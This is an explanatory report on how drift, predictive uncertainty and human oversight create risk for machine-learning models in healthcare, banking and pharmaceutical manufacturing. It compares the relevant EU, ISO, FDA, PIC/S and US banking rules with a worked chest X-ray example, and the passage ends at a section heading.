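# Drift, uncertainty and human oversight as AI risks in regulated settings

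## What are drift, uncertainty and human oversight as risks?

Hospitals, banks and drug manufacturers use machine-learning models for work in which a mistake can injure a patient, deny credit to someone who would have repaid it, or let a faulty batch leave the factory. Such a model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure sets using example data. Regulators or a firm's own validation staff examine the model before anyone relies on it, but their examination cannot permanently settle the risks of drift, uncertainty and human oversight.

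Drift is a change after deployment in a model's inputs, in the relation between inputs and outcomes, or in the model itself. It can alter the model's performance. Predictive uncertainty is the degree of doubt about a particular output, either as the model estimates it or as the evidence warrants. Human oversight covers the arrangements by which people monitor a system, review its outputs and can override or stop it. The risks are that a model that passed its tests may perform worse a year later, that it may give an uncertain answer without indicating the uncertainty, and that the person responsible for catching its errors may miss them.

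### Fixed designs and moving conditions

Product approval traditionally assumes that every unit sold matches the one tested. A manufacturer tests a design, an authority judges the results, and everyone then relies on those results for each unit. A significant change to the design therefore normally needs a new review. This works fairly well for an infusion pump, because the design stays the same and maintenance deals with wear in individual pumps.

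Software with frozen parameters does not wear out, and it produces the same output from the same image in year five as in year one. But its test results depend on the patients, scanners and habits of use involved in the test, as well as on the model. The final draft of the International Organization for Standardization's voluntary guidance on machine-learning medical devices (ISO, 2026) describes the usual sequence, in which developers train a model on one set of data and test it on a separate set, after which clinicians can apply it to new patients. This sequence does not ensure that the new patients remain similar to those in the test set.

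The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes the same point about AI in general. Its voluntary *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) lists risks that are new or greater than in ordinary software, including training data that becomes out of date for the setting where the system runs. NIST also cautions that risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those that emerge in real use.

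Retraining is the obvious remedy for drift, and ISO accepts that a model can need it after a period of use. Developers can retrain the model at planned intervals, or the system can update its parameters automatically from new data while in use, which is called continuous learning. Either method may maintain the approved performance, but the product in use is no longer the one the authority examined. Leaving the model unchanged keeps the approved design, but performance may fall below the approved level.

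### A worked example

In a hypothetical hospital, a model screens 1,000 chest X-rays a day for one finding, which 50 of the images show. The model raises an alert on 90% of the images that show the finding (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of those that don't (its specificity).

| | Finding present | Finding absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Cleared | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

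Two in three alerts are false, which surprises people who have heard that the model is "90% accurate". Images without the finding outnumber images with it by 19 to 1, so the 10% of them that the model wrongly flags outnumber the 90% of real cases that it catches. Of the 860 images the model clears, five are missed cases, or one in 172.

Now suppose a nearby lung clinic closes and its patients come to this hospital, so that 100 images a day show the finding instead of 50. The model's parameters are unchanged, and its sensitivity and specificity are still 90%, but it now raises 180 alerts a day, half of them correct, and misses ten cases instead of five. With the same parameters, it would also miss ten of the original 50 cases if the hospital bought a scanner whose images differed from the training data and sensitivity fell to 80%.

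A few more terms recur in the rules and the research, and the example gives each of them something to refer to.

| Term | Meaning | In the X-ray example |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | The organisation that places a system on the market | The company that sells the screening model |
| Deployer | The organisation that uses the system | The hospital |
| Reference label | The answer accepted as correct for a case | A panel of radiologists' verdict on an image |
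| Calibration | Agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies | Of the images given an 80% chance of the finding, about 80% show it |
| Deferral | A rule by which the system gives no answer on some cases and passes them to a person | Images with middling scores go straight to a radiologist |
| Automation bias | The tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking | A radiologist glances at a "clear" image and moves on |
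| Post-market monitoring | The provider's systematic collection and analysis of data on a system in use | The company gathers confirmed misses from its customers |
| Predetermined change control plan | A plan, authorised in advance by a regulator, for which changes a manufacturer may make and how it will test each one | The company may retrain for new scanners if the new version passes stated tests |

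### Two meanings of risk

A bank's risk department and a medical device maker's safety team can mean different things by "risk". ISO 31000, the voluntary general standard on risk management, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and the effect can be good or bad. ISO 14971, the voluntary standard for medical devices, defines it as the likelihood of harm combined with its severity.

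The general AI standards follow ISO 31000's definition of risk. The main one, ISO/IEC 23894, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023), notes that the difference in definitions "can often cause confusion". According to ISO's draft for medical devices, the ISO 31000 definition suits organisational or business risk management, and healthcare uses the other definition.

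The definitions also differ over whose risks they cover. In his slides *Risk Management and ISO/IEC 23894*, Deussen (2022), the standard's editor, says the standard addresses risks to the organisation and treats effects on individuals and society as part of the organisation's own risk management. He adds that the standard is only guidance, contains no requirements and provides no basis for certification.

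The choice of definition changes what the X-ray hospital focuses on. Under the ISO 14971 definition, it looks first at the five missed patients, considering how often misses happen and how much harm a late diagnosis does. Under the ISO 31000 definition, it starts from an objective, which might be to report every image within a day with its current staff. The 95 false alerts may then matter as much as the five misses because they take up radiologists' time, and the chance that the model saves more time than planned also counts as risk. Under ISO 14971, manufacturers count that upside separately, as a benefit to weigh against the overall risk that remains.

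Other documents combine elements of these definitions or widen the notion of harm. NIST defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the size of its consequences, which resembles ISO 14971, but it allows the consequences to be positive, as ISO 31000 does. The EU AI Act, which is binding law, defines risk in terms of the probability and severity of harm, and counts more things as harm than device engineers are used to. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026), points out that the Act includes discrimination and loss of privacy alongside physical injury, but sets no numerical threshold for how much discrimination or loss of privacy is acceptable. It is hard to see how anyone could set one the way an engineer sets a failure rate.

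"Uncertainty" in the ISO 31000 definition means an organisation's incomplete knowledge of what will happen, whereas predictive uncertainty concerns one output of one model. A hospital can be highly uncertain about next year's patients even when its model's high confidence in its output for a particular image is justified.

### The risk cycle

The procedure is much the same whichever definition an organisation adopts. Deussen compared ISO 31000 with ISO 14971 and the machinery-safety standard ISO 12100, and conjectured that their processes are comparable even though the approaches differ in scope and focus. NIST has also published a crosswalk that matches the clauses of ISO/IEC 23894 to its own framework, and nearly every step has a counterpart.

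Before the cycle begins, the organisation decides what it will tolerate. The hospital might decide to accept at most four missed cases a day. ISO advises device makers to fix a model's performance criteria at the start of development, since test results could otherwise influence the criteria they choose. It also separates those criteria from the criteria for acceptable risk. A model can meet its target of 90% sensitivity and still miss more patients than the hospital is willing to accept.

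Risk identification means listing what could go wrong and which controls already exist to prevent it. In Deussen's outline of ISO/IEC 23894, the list covers what is of value to the organisation, to individuals and to society, then the sources of risk, the possible outcomes, the existing controls and the consequences. For the hospital, one entry might say that a new scanner (source) leads to a missed finding (outcome), a radiologist reads every alert (control), and the patient starts treatment late (consequence). Writing out the entry exposes a gap in the control, because a missed finding raises no alert for the radiologist to read.

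In the analysis step, the hospital assigns a likelihood and a severity to each line. The model misses five cases a day, or one in ten of the patients who have the finding. If one miss in ten leads to lasting injury (an invented figure, like the others), the hospital should expect one injury every two days. In the evaluation step, the hospital compares the result with the criteria. Five misses a day exceed the limit of four, so the hospital must act.

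Risk treatment is an action that removes or reduces a risk, and medical-device standards call it risk control. Deussen's list of options is wider than that definition. An organisation can

- avoid the risk by not starting or continuing the activity;
- take or increase it to pursue an opportunity;
- remove its source;
- change the likelihood;
- change the consequences;
- share it, for instance through contracts or insurance;
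- retain it by informed decision.

Some of these make sense only under the ISO 31000 meaning of risk. Insurance protects the hospital's budget but does nothing for the patient whose diagnosis came late, so it leaves the risk unchanged under the ISO 14971 meaning.

Suppose the hospital reduces the likelihood of a miss by lowering the score at which the model raises an alert. Sensitivity rises to 96% and specificity drops to 80%. Misses fall from five to two, which is within the limit, but alerts rise from 140 to 238, of which 190 are false. The two remaining misses are part of the residual risk, the risk that remains after treatment, which the law does not require to be zero. Teichmann reads the AI Act's requirement that residual risk in high-risk systems be acceptable as a version of the engineers' rule that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", a phrase that does not appear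 in the Act. The assessment should also include the 95 extra false alerts, since tired or sceptical readers may begin to dismiss real ones.

Monitoring checks whether the risk treatment works and whether the earlier analysis still holds. If either check fails, the organisation starts the process again. This step matters more than usual for AI because, according to ISO/IEC, the systems change, sometimes on their own, and so do customers' expectations and legal requirements. NIST adds that some risks are latent when a developer first measures them and grow as the system adapts. The hospital's figure of two misses a day, for example, is based on the patients and scanners it had when it made the calculation.

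### A process, a property and a control

Drift, predictive uncertainty and human oversight enter this cycle at different points, because they are different kinds of thing.

Drift is a process that happens over time to a model in its setting, so no single X-ray can show it. In the terms of the cycle, it is a source of risk because it can create hazards, such as a higher rate of missed findings, that can harm people. But drift doesn't always create hazards. If the hospital's new patients happened to have clearer images, the inputs would have drifted and the model might do better.

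Predictive uncertainty is a property of an output and is present from the first day, before any drift. For example, two images can both trigger an alert, one with a score just over the threshold and the other with a score near the maximum. Uncertainty becomes a hazard when it is hidden or when a stated probability is wrong. If the system reports it accurately, it gives the radiologist useful information and can be used in a deferral rule.

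Human oversight is a form of risk treatment, which an organisation uses to reduce risks that come from elsewhere. It becomes a risk itself when people rely on it and it fails. If a hospital assumes in its safety case that a radiologist will catch half of the cases its AI model misses, and the radiologist catches none, the residual risk is double what the hospital believes, even though the model has not changed.

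Grouping drift, uncertainty and human oversight together is an analytic choice that the main frameworks do not make. None of them is among NIST's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, which include safety, fairness and privacy. They are scattered across the appendices and the table of recommended outcomes that makes up NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), which NIST is now revising. ISO/IEC 23894 does not use them as headings either. *ISO/IEC 23894:2023*, a summary by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), lists the standard's 11 objectives and seven risk sources, and the closest matches are broader categories.

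| | In the NIST framework | Nearest headings in ISO/IEC 23894 |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | A reason for more frequent maintenance; monitoring of systems in production | Risk sources related to machine learning; system life cycle issues |
| Predictive uncertainty | Documenting a system's "knowledge limits"; failing safely beyond them | None close; complexity of environment overlaps in part |
| Human oversight | Defined roles and documented processes for oversight; means to override or deactivate a system | Level of automation |

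The match is loosest for uncertainty. A system's knowledge limits are the conditions beyond which it should not be trusted, but a model can be very unsure about an image well within those limits. Medical-device guidance divides the subject in another way. ISO's draft adopts an earlier standards-body report's list of what sets AI devices apart, namely training, level of autonomy and explainability. Human oversight appears there as a consequence of autonomy and is described as "critical" for safe use because the device may act with little or no direct action by a user.

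The case for grouping them anyway is that they lie along one path from error to harm. For the X-ray hospital, the number of patients sent home undiagnosed is roughly

missed cases × share that the system does not flag as doubtful × share of those that people fail to catch.

Suppose the system flags one of the five daily misses as doubtful and a radiologist then finds it. Spot checks of cleared images catch half of the other four, so two patients go home undiagnosed. If drift doubles the misses to ten and the same proportions are flagged and caught, four patients go home undiagnosed. Those proportions may well not hold, because the unfamiliar images behind the extra misses could also be harder for the radiologist to read, and the model's scores on them could be misleading.

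Because the three terms multiply, an organisation cannot sensibly rank them against each other. If a risk register scores drift "high", uncertainty "medium" and oversight "low" as separate causes of harm, it will count the same missed patient more than once. Readers also won't see how much the low score for oversight depends on drift and uncertainty.

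## What do regulators require for each of the three?

Regulators in different sectors treat the three risks differently. The EU AI Act has long provisions on monitoring and human oversight but little on how sure a system is about a particular output. US banking guidance is mostly about whether a model still performs as expected, and the device standards treat all three risks as part of general safety engineering. Only the proposed rules for medicines factories have separate clauses for drift, uncertainty and oversight.

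The requirements differ just as much in legal force. The AI Act is binding law, but the relevant duties do not apply yet. ISO's guidance for medical devices is voluntary, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued its guidance on AI-enabled devices as a draft. The medicines rules are also a draft. The US banking agencies have finalised their guidance, but have promised not to criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

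### Which systems the AI Act covers, and from when

Most duties in the AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, and a system can be high-risk in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including assessing a person's creditworthiness. Annex I lists EU product laws. A system is high-risk if it is a product under one of those laws, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside body to assess the product. A bank's credit-scoring model is therefore high-risk under Annex III, and the X-ray model is high-risk under Annex I, which includes the EU's medical device regulation. Neither annex lists EU medicines law, so a model that inspects vials on a filling line will usually fall outside the high-risk rules.

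Under the original Act, the high-risk duties would have started on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for Annex I systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both dates. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 14*. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first original deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). In the recitals, the European Union attributes the postponement to delays in producing technical standards and in setting up the national bodies that were to supervise and assess compliance.

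Many compliance guides still list the old dates. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act deployer complete operator guide*, for example, gives 2 August 2026 as the date under current law and describes the postponement as not yet adopted. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks the amendments in the text of the Act, is a safer source for checking a duty.

The position of medical devices under Annex I of the Act was in dispute until May 2026. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A of the annex, alongside the product law, but apply to products in Section B only when the EU writes them into that sector's own rules. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) records that the trade body wanted a single route to compliance through device law and did not get it. Devices, including laboratory diagnostics, stayed in Section A, as Taylor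 Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains. Machinery received what Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus provisional deal announced* describes as a full exemption from the Act's direct application.

Device makers got a smaller concession. Where product law already provides equivalent protection, the Commission may adopt a delegated act that limits a specific AI Act requirement for specified products. Until it does, manufacturers must satisfy both laws. LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) reports that on 16 December 2025 the Commission separately proposed moving devices to Section B. The Omnibus did not make that change, so a manufacturer that plans on it is relying on future legislation.

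### What the Act requires

Several articles are relevant to drift. Article 9 requires the provider to manage risk throughout the system's life and to take account of what monitoring finds. Article 15 requires the system to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy and perform consistently over the same period, and to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies within it or in its environment.

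It isn't clear that a gradual change in a hospital's patients counts as an inconsistency in the environment. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal shortcomings in Article 15 and interpret its robustness and cybersecurity provisions as requiring resilience against performance disruptions. That interpretation fits a faulty sensor better than a patient population that ages over five years. The requirement of consistent performance is probably the better legal basis for a duty to address slow drift.

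*Article 15* is more specific about systems that keep learning after release. Their providers must eliminate feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs, or reduce the risk of them as far as possible. Suppose the X-ray hospital files every image that the model clears as "finding absent" and the model then learns from those files. Each missed case teaches the model to miss similar ones. The duty does not clearly cover a frozen model that its provider retrains by hand every year on the same files.

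The European Commission's *Article 72* sets the main duty on drift. Providers must actively and systematically collect, document and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime, and use the data to evaluate whether the system still complies. The data may come from deployers or other sources. Under Article 26, deployers must monitor the system according to its instructions for use and, where relevant, inform the provider. They must also make sure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as they control those data.

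Neither article requires the hospital to check whether the model was right to clear an image. Without reference labels for at least a sample of those images, the X-ray company can count the model's alerts, and perhaps the false ones, but not the cases it missed.

The Omnibus also replaced the legally binding template for the monitoring plan, which the original Article 72 required by February 2026, with guidance that includes a template. The European Commission must issue this guidance by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin for credit-scoring models. A device maker that already runs a monitoring plan under device law may add the AI Act's elements to it, and so may a bank with governance duties under EU financial law, provided the result protects people equally well.

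The Act requires much less on predictive uncertainty. Article 15 requires providers to declare accuracy levels and the metrics behind them in the instructions for use. Article 13 adds that the instructions must cover the system's limitations and the circumstances that could affect its accuracy, and must help deployers interpret the output where applicable. These disclosures describe the system as a whole, so the X-ray company could declare a sensitivity and specificity of 90% and its customers would still have no way to tell a doubtful alert from a confident one. A provider might decide that overseers need a confidence display to interpret the output correctly, but none of these articles requires one.

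The Act's rules on human oversight are far more developed. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, a provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the product, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The people in charge must be able to

- understand the system's capacities and limits and spot unexpected performance;
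- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure.

Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This division of labour makes sense, because the hospital chooses its own radiologists but depends on the X-ray company to design the screen. However, it also lets each assume that the other has dealt with the most difficult part of oversight.

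Article 14 requires human oversight to be effective, but the Act does not specify how to measure effectiveness. The provider must help a radiologist, for example, stay aware of automation bias, and a warning during training might be enough to meet that requirement. But a radiologist who knows all about the bias can still fail to notice when the system wrongly marks a scan "clear". According to *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) from VDE, the German electrical engineering association, a forthcoming European standard, EN 18229-1, is expected to turn these legal duties into engineering and governance methods. Until the standard is published, each provider has to work out its own methods.

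The Omnibus has relaxed a duty on training. Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". Now they must take measures to support its development. The European Union says it made the change because the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened small firms most. Article 26 still requires trained overseers for high-risk systems, so the change mainly affects everyone else who handles the outputs.

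### Medical devices

Medical device manufacturers mostly manage AI risks through ISO 14971, and ISO wrote its machine-learning guidance, ISO/TS 24971-2, as a companion to that standard. Voting on the final draft closed on 21 May 2026. The guidance applies ISO 14971's existing process and requirements to devices that use machine learning, without adding to either. It does not cover devices built on large language models or other generative AI.

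Drift falls under clause 10 of ISO 14971, on production and post-production activities, which covers collecting information, reviewing it and acting on it. The manufacturer must review whether new hazards have appeared, whether a risk it once accepted is still acceptable, and whether the state of the art has advanced. For the X-ray company, a new scanner at a customer's hospital could change the answer to either of the first two questions. The third is easy to overlook, but a model whose sensitivity stays at 90% for six years may become unacceptable if competing models reach 97% in that time.

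Requirements address predictive uncertainty mainly through what the manufacturer discloses. ISO lists performance, limitations, assumptions and residual risks among the information that makes a system transparent, and has a clause on disclosing significant residual risks. It also warns that disclosing some details can compromise security or privacy.

For oversight, the guidance has an annex on devices with a level of autonomy. Other annexes cover examples of hazards and characteristics that affect safety. ISO also specifies that the risk management team should include machine-learning and software specialists, people who know the clinical workflow, and usability engineers who can judge how users might misread an output. A team made up only of programmers could easily list "the radiologist checks the result" as a control without knowing that the radiologist has 20 seconds for each image.

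ISO 14971 also ranks risk controls. Manufacturers should first try to make the design itself safe, then add protective measures to the device, and only then rely on safety information and training for users. Two controls that might both appear in a compliance file as "human oversight" can therefore rank differently. A software rule that withholds an answer on doubtful images and sends them to a radiologist is a protective measure, while a sentence in the manual advising radiologists to be careful with such images is safety information, the weakest kind of control.

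In the United States, the FDA published *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* as draft guidance in January 2025. Even final FDA guidance is non-binding, but manufacturers follow it closely because FDA staff review their applications. The draft covers devices from design to use. It recommends that applications include test results for relevant patient groups, an account of how people will use the device and, in some cases, a plan for monitoring performance after release. A manufacturer that expects to update its model can also submit a predetermined change control plan.

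The draft recommends giving test results with confidence intervals, which readers can mistake for a measure of predictive uncertainty. If the X-ray model finds 45 of the 50 positive images in a test, its measured sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 79% to 96%. A larger test would narrow the interval. The hospital can use the interval to judge how far to trust the 90% figure, but not how far to trust the model on the next patient's image.

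### Medicines manufacturing

Good manufacturing practice (GMP) is the set of rules that inspectors apply to medicines factories. The EU publishes guidelines to interpret these rules, and *Annex 22* is a proposed addition on AI from the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an international network of inspectorates. PIC/S and the European Commission consulted jointly on the text in 2025.

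The annex is not yet in force. The European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026) reported in February that the consultation had drawn about 1,300 comments and that it expected to publish a final document by the end of the year. The draft would bar generative models and models that keep learning from critical uses. But according to EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, the agency held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 to gather evidence on whether manufacturers could use such models safely. In November 2026, compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari still described the annex as a consultation draft whose wording could change (*What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, Pharmaceutical Online).

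The draft is still the most concrete of the texts. It begins with a description of the "input sample space", meaning all the common and rare variations in the data that the model will receive. Clause 10 then sets out several defences against drift. The manufacturer should put the model and the process around it under change control and evaluate any change, including one to the physical objects that the model examines, to decide whether the model needs a new test. It should also monitor the model's performance regularly, monitor whether inputs still lie within the sample space, and define metrics for input drift.

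Performance monitoring and input monitoring can produce different results. If a glass supplier slightly changes the tint of its vials, input monitoring might detect the change on the first day, even if the model still catches every crack. If a lamp above the line weakens (the draft gives a change in lighting as an example), performance may fall, but the factory will see this only after checking some of the model's decisions.

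Bhandari describes a client that used a model outside the conditions it was trained on. The company had built a tool to classify manufacturing deviations, meaning departures from approved procedure, by risk. The quality team approved every classification, and each looked reasonable. A periodic review then found that the tool had rated every deviation from one site as medium or low risk. That site did packaging, but developers had trained the tool on data from a sterile manufacturing site. When the tool didn't find words such as "sterile", it gave a low or medium rating, although some of the deviations deserved a high one. This is one consultant's account of an unnamed client, so it isn't evidence of how common such failures are, but it shows why the clauses on change control and input monitoring are needed as well as a reviewer. Under change control, the company would have assessed the new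 site before anyone used the tool there.

Clause 9 deals with uncertainty in individual outputs. During testing, the system should log a confidence score for each prediction where applicable. Models should also have a threshold so that they make predictions only when suitable. PIC/S in effect recommends deferral, since the manufacturer should consider having the model mark very low-confidence cases as "undecided". A serious omission is that the clause doesn't require the manufacturer to check that the scores are calibrated. If a model gives a score of 95% to vials that it classifies correctly only 80% of the time, a threshold of 90% will let through many of the cases it is supposed to hold back.

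Clauses 3.3 and 10.5 cover human oversight. They apply where a model informs an operator's decision and the manufacturer has reduced its testing of the model because of that operator. The description of the model's intended use should then include the operator's responsibility. The manufacturer should monitor the operator's training and consistency "like any other manual process", and keep records. Depending on how critical the process is and how much testing the model has had, the operator may have to review or test every output.

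The Pharmaceutical Online article calls this a trade, in which a company can test the model less if it makes the reviewer a documented and monitored part of the process. It describes monitoring the reviewer as the harder part, since most teams have more practice at testing software than at showing that a person reviews consistently. The trade is sensible, and unusual in requiring evidence for the human check too. Oddly, though, the clauses on monitoring the reviewer don't apply if a company tests its model fully and also has a person review the outputs, even though drift could later make the company depend on that review.

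In the United States, the FDA has already enforced a duty of human review in medicines manufacturing. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) describes the agency's April 2026 warning letter to a company that had used AI to write product specifications, procedures and production records. The FDA told the company that an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent, and it treated the failure to review as a violation of binding manufacturing rules. The draft Annex 22 would let the amount of review vary with the amount of testing, but the FDA's wording does not. It also does not specify how thorough the review must be, which the National Law Review says gives quality staff a reason not to reduce review even when a tool has proved reliable.

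### US banking

US banks had guidance on model risk long before most of them used machine learning. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7, issued in 2011, on 17 April 2026. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued the same text. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and does not cover generative or agentic AI.

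The guidance has two main ways to deal with drift. Ongoing monitoring evaluates whether a model performs as expected, given changes in products, clients, data or markets. Outcomes analysis compares its outputs with what later happened. If a model gave each of 1,000 borrowers a 3% chance of defaulting within a year, the bank should expect 30 defaults. Chance would be a poor explanation for 55 defaults if the loans failed independently, because a total above 41 would occur only about 2% of the time. But loans don't fail independently, since a recession can push up defaults among many borrowers at once. The bank therefore has to work out whether the model is wrong about its borrowers or the economy has changed for all of them. It can then consider adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding the model.

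This comparison is also the closest the guidance comes to addressing predictive uncertainty. Checking forecast defaults against actual ones tests the model's calibration, at least on average. But a model can predict the right total while overstating the risk of some borrowers and understating that of others. The guidance does not provide for flagging individual applicants whose scores are doubtful. It recommends instead that people who use a model understand its limitations and supplement its output with other analysis.

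The central idea in oversight is "effective challenge", which the Federal Reserve defines as critical analysis by objective experts who evaluate model risk and bring about appropriate changes. These experts need enough expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get changes made. Firms are most likely to neglect the last condition. For example, a validation team can document a credit model's failures well and still be overruled by the business unit that earns money from it.

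Effective challenge differs from the oversight in Article 14 of the AI Act. An Article 14 overseer watches a system in operation and can reverse a particular decision, such as the rejection of one person's application. A bank's challengers examine the model as a whole and may never see an individual application, so they can more easily notice a pattern like the one at the packaging site but are less able to help the applicant.

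The definition of model risk also limits what the guidance can do for applicants. It covers the potential for adverse financial consequences, such as losses or errors in financial statements. If a credit model drifts and starts refusing people who would have repaid, the definition covers the bank's lost business but leaves the effect on a family that can't get a mortgage to other laws.

The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the Federal Reserve promises that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism. According to a footnote, supervisors can still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. The new text is also less prescriptive. SR 11-7 advised banks to review each model at least once a year, while the new text lets the timing vary with the model and its use. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026)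 also withdraws the agency's handbook for examiners on the subject and its 1997 guidance on credit scoring. It says that the agencies plan to issue a request for information on model risk management, including banks' use of AI.

Much of this flexibility is reasonable. A bank may have hundreds of models, and reviewing a minor one every year wastes the time of people who could be examining the credit model. The Federal Reserve wants banks to match their effort to a model's "materiality", which depends on its purpose and on how much business relies on it. But the bank judges materiality itself, and rating a model as material creates more work for the bank.

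### The requirements side by side

| | Legal force | Drift | Predictive uncertainty | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding law; high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) | Consistent performance; lifetime monitoring by the provider; monitoring in use by the deployer | Declared accuracy and limitations for the system; no duty to state confidence in each output | Design for effective oversight; awareness of automation bias; power to override and stop; competent overseers |
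| ISO/TS 24971-2 (devices) | Voluntary guidance; final-draft vote closed in May 2026 | Collection and review of information after release, then action | Disclosure of limitations and significant residual risks | Annex on autonomy; usability and clinical expertise on the risk team |
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | Issued as a draft in January 2025; non-binding even when final | Monitoring plan for some devices | Confidence intervals for test results | Account of how people will use the device |
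| Draft EU GMP Annex 22 | Draft guideline | Change control; monitoring of performance and of inputs | Logged confidence scores; "undecided" as a possible output | Monitoring of operators where the company has reduced model testing |
| SR 26-2 (US banks) | Final guidance, non-binding | Ongoing monitoring; outcomes analysis | Understanding of model limitations; no provision for individual outputs | Effective challenge by independent experts |

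The requirements on predictive uncertainty are the weakest of the three. Only the draft Annex 22 directly addresses what a model should do when its prediction for a case is uncertain, and it requires the manufacturer only to consider an "undecided" output. One reason may be that regulators developed these regimes for products and models whose average performance was the natural thing to test. A regulator can check average performance before approval, but uncertainty about a particular image arises only when the model receives that image.

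Each regime also leaves a different gap for an organisation that falls under it alone. A US bank could have first-rate validators but no rule about when a loan officer should question a score. A European hospital could give its radiologists every power in Article 14 without anyone independent examining a full year of the model's errors. Either could adopt the missing control from the other regime.

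### Who sets the thresholds?

None of these documents specifies how much drift is too much, how confident a model must be before it gives an answer, or what share of errors a reviewer must catch. The numbers they do contain, such as the $30 billion threshold in the banking guidance, concern things that an inspector can easily count. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, the European Commission's text of Article 14 requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum. Article 26 requires deployers to keep the system's logs for at least six months.

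Regulators expect firms to set their own metrics and thresholds. Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" they defined beforehand. The Federal Reserve refers to a bank's own performance thresholds and suggests that persistent deviations beyond them may warrant changes to the model.

The draft Annex 22 comes closest to setting a limit that the firm doesn't choose itself. Under its "no decrease" clause, a model's acceptance criteria must be at least as high as the performance of the process it replaces. If human inspectors catch 85% of defective vials, the criterion for the model can't be lower than 85%. The factory must therefore measure how well its inspectors perform, which many factories have probably never done.

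This relative floor is low if the inspectors were poor, and it can be hard to apply. Suppose the model catches 90 of 100 defective vials in a test. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 83% to 95%, so the factory can't rule out that the model is worse than the inspectors. If it catches 360 of 400, the interval is about 87% to 93%, and the factory can rule that out. PIC/S would require a test set large enough for "adequate statistical confidence", but leaves the factory to decide what is adequate. The model might also catch more defective vials than the inspectors but reject more good ones, and the clause provides no way to weigh one against the other.

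The best argument for leaving thresholds to firms is that the same figure can have different consequences in different places. In the X-ray hospital, a sensitivity of 90% led to twice as many missed patients after the lung clinic closed. The harm from each miss also depends on the disease and on whether another test follows soon. A single legal minimum would be too strict for some uses and too lax for others, and developers might aim for the minimum even where they could do better. According to EMA's notes, regulators told industry representatives that many issues depend on context, so very detailed rules may not be feasible, and that companies are responsible for compliance.

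However, the firm that chooses the threshold also pays for acting on it. If the X-ray company decided to investigate only when sensitivity fell below 80%, a new scanner that lowered it from 90% to exactly 80% would double the misses without triggering an investigation. A bank that acts when defaults exceed the forecast by half would respond to the 55 defaults in the earlier example, but a bank that waits until they reach twice the forecast would not. Both banks could say they monitor against established thresholds, and an outsider comparing their reports would learn little about which model was performing worse.

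Small organisations may not know how to set a threshold at all. At the meeting with regulators, industry associations asked for templates, checklists and worked examples on evidence and validation. They did not ask for fixed limits, and they wanted a more flexible approach to AI in manufacturing. This suggests that firms would welcome help with how to set thresholds, even if they want to choose the limits themselves.

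On balance, the argument from context supports letting a firm set the level of its threshold, but not letting it keep the threshold to itself or decide afterwards what a breach means. A regulator could let the X-ray company choose its own figure and still require it to fix the figure before release, justify it, disclose it to customers and state what it will do if performance falls below it. The AI Act will require part of this. The company will have to declare an accuracy level in its instructions and check continuing compliance under Article 72, so a prolonged fall below that level will be hard to defend, and the hospital will have a figure to hold the company to. A US bank's thresholds remain internal, and if the bank has none, an examiner can't criticise it based on the guidance alone.

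## Why does a deployed model drift, and what harm has followed?

A frozen model performs worse over time only if something around it changes, such as the cases it receives, the equipment that records them, the outcome it predicts or the way people use it. Providers can also change the model itself by retraining it or, with language models, by replacing it without telling customers. There is now fairly good evidence that deployed models lose performance in these ways, but much less on how many people have been harmed as a result, because hardly anyone collects that information.

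### What can change

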